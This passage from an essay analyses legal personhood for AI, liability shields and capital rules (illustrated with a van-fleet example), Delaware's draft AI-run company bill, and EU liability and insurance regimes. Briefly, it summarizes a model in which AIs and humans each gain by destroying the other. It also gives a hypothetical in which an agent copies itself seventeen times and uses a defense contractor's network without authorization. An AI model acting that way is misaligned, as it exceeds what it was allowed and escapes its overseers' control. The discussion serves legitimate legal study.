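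If the owner cannot control the robot, making her its director will not give her control. The developer may be a better choice because it can change the robot's behavior through software updates, but it would have a conflict of interest. The robot's best defense against the pedestrian's claim might be that the developer designed it badly, and the developer is unlikely to argue this. An independent administrator, like those courts appoint for insolvent companies, could make that argument but could not control the robot any better.

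The letter is therefore wrong if it means that no legislature could make a robot a legal entity. A legislature could do so by requiring a named human with real control and real duties. But personhood does not create such a human, and where one already exists, a company will usually serve the same purpose.

### How a limited status could grow

Critics also fear that a status granted for commercial convenience will extend beyond commerce. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges while avoiding accountability, and that robot personhood would take this further. Boyle's *The Line* (2024) counts the fight over corporate rights among the "personhood wars", alongside fights over animals and the beginning of life.

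Critics can point to a good example in US history. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the abolition of slavery, guarantees equal protection of the laws to "any person". In 1886, in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, the Chief Justice announced that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether this guarantee covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The written opinion did not decide the point, but the court reporter printed the remark above it. Later courts treated the remark as law, though no legislature had voted to give railroads the protection of an amendment written with freed slaves in mind.

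Something similar could happen more directly in Europe. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". If an EU law made robots legal persons so that victims could sue them, a robot's lawyer could argue that the protocol now protected the robot's property against the state, without having to show that the robot felt or wanted anything.

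Legal persons do not automatically gain more rights, though. American corporations still have no right against self-incrimination after more than a century of litigation. The growth objection is also in tension with the human-backing objection. If corporations have rights such as religious freedom only because of the people behind them, as the *Hobby Lobby* majority reasoned, then the analogy does not support giving those rights to an AI with nobody behind it, and the risk of growth is smaller. If the rights do not depend on people, the case for extending them to an AI is stronger, but the lack of people behind it is a weaker reason to refuse it personhood. A critic can hold both views by applying them to different rights, but has to specify which view applies to each right.

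Defenders reply that a legislature can choose which rights to grant. Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the three law professors and philosophers who proposed the A-corp, want AIs to have the basic private law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, in order to keep humans safe. They model humans and capable AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI that can own things and trade has something to lose from a war. An AI-run company may not be enough for this purpose, because an AI gains little from keeping a bargain if the profits belong to somebody else.

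Salib and Goldstein stress that only certain rights will do, which answers the fear that personhood must come as a single package. Kurki's bundle account supports the same answer, since each element needs its own justification. Neither answers the political fear that AI systems with some rights could use them to gain others. Corporations gained rights partly because they could afford to keep going to court, and an AI that owned property could pay lawyers and lobbyists too. A narrow statute would slow this down, but judges interpreting a constitution do not have to follow the statute's list. Anyone proposing commercial rights for AI systems should probably say in advance what would stop the systems from using their wealth to gain more rights.

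### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022, Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. AI was only one target of these laws, which also cover rivers and animals.

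State statutes that deny personhood to AI would block an electronic person under state law. They would probably not block an AI-run company, because the company is the legal person and the software is not. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organizations, and an LLC is an organization whether a human or a program chooses its suppliers. A judge who already disliked an LLC with no members might cite such a statute as evidence of public policy, arguing that the company was personhood for software under another name. But the statutes deny AI a legal status without limiting how a company makes its decisions.

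A legislature that wants to stop AI-run companies has to regulate management directly. House Bill 469, which Ohio legislators introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity, as well as deny them personhood. A company could still get around this ban by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the manager never made a decision, despite having signed every contract.

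## Who pays when an AI with its own legal identity causes harm

Supporters of a legal identity for AI argue that it would give victims a defendant with money of its own. Critics reply that it would protect the humans who profit from liability. Both can be right about the same company, depending on the size of the losses. If an AI-run company with $1 million causes an injury with losses of $300,000, the victim has an obvious defendant and can recover everything. If the losses are $10 million, the company can pay only a tenth of them, and the owner normally keeps the profits paid out in earlier years.

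Limited liability has always had this effect, and people who choose to deal with a company can protect themselves against it. A supplier who doubts that a company will pay can ask for cash in advance or a personal guarantee from the owner, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to ask for either. The amount of money in the company also affects how hard the owner tries to prevent such accidents.

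### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent drives a business's fleet of delivery vans, and each year there is a 1% chance that the fleet causes an accident costing $10 million. The owner could pay outside experts $50,000 a year to test the agent, which would cut that chance to 0.2%.

An owner who must pay for all the harm expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages without testing and $20,000 with it. Testing costs $50,000 and saves $80,000, so the owner buys it. If the fleet belongs to a company with $1 million and the owner can lose no more than that, testing saves only $8,000, by cutting the expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000, so the owner skips it. Because testing lowers the chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, it pays for itself only if the owner has at least $6.25 million at stake ($50,000 divided by 0.008).

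If the owner splits the fleet among ten companies with $100,000 each, the chance of an accident somewhere in the fleet is still 1%, but the van that crashes belongs to only one company. The victim can collect $100,000, or 1% of the harm, and testing saves the owner $800 a year.

| Most the owner can lose in one accident | Expected yearly loss without testing | Expected yearly loss with testing | Saving | Worth $50,000? |
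|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| $6.25 million | $62,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $800 | No |

The example leaves out the owner's conscience, the damage to the business's reputation and any claim that the owner was personally careless. But its ten companies are realistic. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian badly hurt by a New York taxi sued the man behind ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The state's highest court refused to make him pay personally on those facts alone. The judges said that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

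### Cheap companies and shared models

If taxi owners could do this in the 1960s, anyone arguing against AI-run companies in particular needs to show that AI makes the problem worse. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank tries to show this in a November 2026 paper, which Legal Theory Blog summarizes and recommends in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, and asks when that grant still leaves people with enough reason to be careful.

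One difference is that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business over many of them, each with little money. This weakens rules that set a capital requirement for each entity. In the van example, a rule that scaled capital to the size of each business would let ten small companies hold a tenth as much each, although any one van could still do $10 million of harm. A flat minimum of $6.25 million per company would discourage splitting, but it would also keep most small businesses out.

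Another difference is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers ten unrelated van companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million accident. It can expect about one claim a decade and set its prices accordingly. If all ten use the same model and the accidents come from one defect in it, the insurer may see no claims for a century and then ten at once, for $100 million.

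Only the developer can fix such a defect, but Zucca argues that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to securitization, in which a lender sells its loans to investors. The victims are like the investors, except that they cannot price the risk. Lenders who securitize loans must keep at least 5% of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose. In the van example, where the unpaid loss is $9 million, a 5% share would be only $450,000. Zucca calculates that developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using their models cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe their safety work.

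He also warns against copying the capital rules for insurers, which must hold enough to survive 99.5% of years. That standard does not cover a disaster with a 0.4% yearly chance, so a company could meet it without setting aside any capital for the disaster, and making the disaster less likely would not reduce the capital it must hold.

Zucca leaves room for AI entities to have limited liability. He would add up liability across all entities under common control, and make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. He would also judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. Adding up the ten van companies would only bring the stake back to $1 million, far below $6.25 million, so his approach depends mainly on developer liability. That will lead to disputes over whether the model was defective or the company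 used it badly.

### Which AI is the defendant

All of this assumes the victim knows which company's AI caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that gets permission to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents used a defense contractor's network without authorization. Several no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

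The three authors distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the system that misbehaved. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

Their answer to both is the human-owned, AI-run A-corp. An action would count as an A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the owners could be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. They rely on competition for thick identification. AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the AIs managing an A-corp would share control only with others that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would lose their resources and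 fail, and the survivors would respond to the threat of damages much as a well-run business does.

The thin half of the proposal is persuasive because it resembles the checks that banks already make on their customers. The thick half is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. It also has the same problem as the van example, because an AI in charge of a company with $100,000 has no more to lose than the company does. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, since anyone who wanted to avoid liability could leave the certificate off.

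### Delaware's draft bill

An AI agent called Luna already manages an experimental shop in San Francisco, where it sets the prices, chooses the stock and hires the staff (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may let such an agent be the legally recognized manager of a company. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Nobody had introduced it as a bill as of November 19, and Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects that to happen in 2027.

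An AIC would be a company managed by an AI agent that could legally bind it. The draft extends the word "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to the manager, but this gives the agent no property or rights of its own. Only the company's owner could start a lawsuit in the company's name.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, a human or a Delaware company or trust. An AIC with no member would dissolve, so Bayern's ownerless company could not take this form. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, so two AICs could not own each other. If an AIC lost its AI agent, its member would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

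Under § 81-102, an AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it meets five conditions. It must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by at least a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. For the van company, the outcome would depend on whether the figure was closer to $100,000 or to $6.25 million.

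AICs would at first exist only in a supervised 30-month trial, with each test lasting up to 24 months. A committee of state officials, lawyers and technologists would approve every applicant and could exempt it from particular state rules. The applicant would need a way to switch the agent off, and the state could order the company to dissolve. This answers part of the objection in the 2018 open letter, because somebody would have the power to stop the AI.

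During the trial, an AIC could test its business only with other organizations, not with individual consumers. Before dealing with an organization, it would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, and that Delaware does not endorse the test. People who have no dealings with the AIC, such as pedestrians, would get no such warning. Applicants must describe the risks to these outsiders, but the standard for approval mentions only the protection of the AIC's business partners.

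### When the member has to pay

Bayern left open whether fraud would be harder to police when software controls the company, and Section 81-103 addresses that question. The law would presume that the AI agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can work out from its training and abilities. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could have foreseen. So if an AIC sold a machine as safe while its records showed a fault, the buyer would not have to prove what went on inside the model.

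These presumptions apply to the agent and the company, not to the member. Petrin (2026) suggests that AI may eventually move corporate law toward holding the company itself accountable, with managers' personal fault mattering little. An AIC would already be close to that point because its manager is software. Victims would therefore depend even more on how much money the AIC had.

Under Section 81-303, if the company was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, the member would not be liable merely because the AIC was its agent or instrument. The member would still be liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Neither exception would apply if a van ran someone over while making an ordinary delivery.

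The draft also leaves members liable under other law for their own conduct. American courts often treat a precaution as part of reasonable care when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If testing costs $50,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected harm, a pedestrian could argue that the member was negligent to refuse it. The member's lawyers would answer that the statute expects members to leave the business to the agent. Courts might decide more cases on this question than on the listed exceptions.

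A capital requirement could remove most of the member's liability shield. Section 81-402 requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and § 81-403 lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. A company with $1 million is plainly undercapitalized after a $10 million accident, so the victim, now a creditor, could demand that the member make up the difference. On that reading, the member has the full $10 million at stake and will pay for the testing.

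But § 81-303 provides that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. The wording of the duty to add capital favors the victim, but the purpose of the draft favors the member. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to join the trial. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that the business law scholar Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended.

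Even a victim who won this argument might collect little. Only organizations can apply to the trial, so the member would be another company, whose own owners have limited liability. That company would have to prove when it applied that it had enough capital, but it might no longer have the money two years later. Insurance for the AIC would be optional.

### The sponsors and their critics

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) publicly support the plan, arguing that a ban on autonomous businesses would fail and that, without a lawful form in the United States, the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC would keep records, hold capital and give victims a specific entity to claim damages from. They say the trial would let legislators gather evidence before deciding on a permanent law.

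Stan points out in *Delaware AIC* (2026) that the plan's advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. The official, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee. The founder, John Nay, co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article with Gervais and runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, puts Norm Ai's value at $1.2 billion in June 2026. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would add to them. These interests are a reason to want an independent estimate of the capital an AIC needs, though they don't make the advocates' argument wrong.

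The offshore argument is reasonable for businesses that want American customers and a good reputation. It is weaker for people who want to avoid liability, because they could stay out of the trial whether or not Delaware held one. The trial will also provide little evidence about splitting, since a committee has to approve every AIC. Splitting would become a danger if the form later moves into ordinary Delaware law, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes. The draft has no rule that adds up the liabilities of AICs with the same owner. Its annual tax of $1,000 per company would discourage some splitting. In the van example, the extra $9,000 in tax for ten companies would cancel the $9,000 that the owner saves in expected damages, but the tax would hardly matter with larger risks.

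Secrecy makes the problem worse. The public certificate would name the member but not the people behind it, and the records that companies submit to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a victim of one van company might never find out about the other nine. The A-corp proposal is better on this point because it would require identifiable human owners.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state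 AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

### Making developers and operators liable

The main alternative is to give the AI no legal identity and make the people who build or use it pay. In the United States this mostly means negligence law. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defense of using negligence to govern the development and release of large AI models while there is little regulation. Negligence law does not require a new kind of legal person, but the victim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a developer's systems.

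The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale through updates they control, which matters for a robot whose behavior changes over time.

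Under these rules the pedestrian could sue the maker of the van or of its AI, and splitting the fleet into ten companies would not help the maker. This is close to Zucca's second remedy, though the directive doesn't require developers to hold capital. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, which is a large gap. If an AI agent makes a ruinous trade or cheats a supplier, the victim has to rely on contract law, fraud law or national rules on negligence.

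A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against a careless operator, rather than a manufacturer, therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

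Some writers worry that heavy liability would prevent useful technology from being developed. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* argues that innovative American technologies have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches. The launches are a poor precedent for a liability shield on its own, because US law requires launch companies to insure against claims by outsiders, up to a limit, and provides for government help with losses above it.

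### What compulsory insurance could do

Insurance can compensate victims without making the AI a legal person. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured car injures someone while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was responsible. The victim can immediately claim against a solvent defendant, and the insurer, which has lawyers and engineers, handles the dispute over fault. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution also proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

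Insurance could also restore the incentive to be careful. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, $10 million of cover for the van fleet would cost $100,000 a year without testing and $20,000 with it. Testing would save the owner $80,000 a year, as much as it would without limited liability. The owner would gain nothing by splitting the fleet among several companies if each had to insure against a $10 million accident, because the combined premiums would still reflect the whole fleet's risk. Delaware could get much of this benefit by making insurance a condition of limited liability.

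The scheme works only if the insurer can check that the testing was done and is effective. If the insurer charges careful and careless owners the same premium, owners have no reason to pay for testing. A low legal minimum would also leave victims with too little insurance to cover their losses, like the injured pedestrian in *Walkovszky*. An ordinary insurer would struggle to absorb the losses if a defect made thousands of companies' agents fail on the same day. For losses of that kind, either the developer would need capital of its own or a government would have to back the insurers, as it does for rocket launches.
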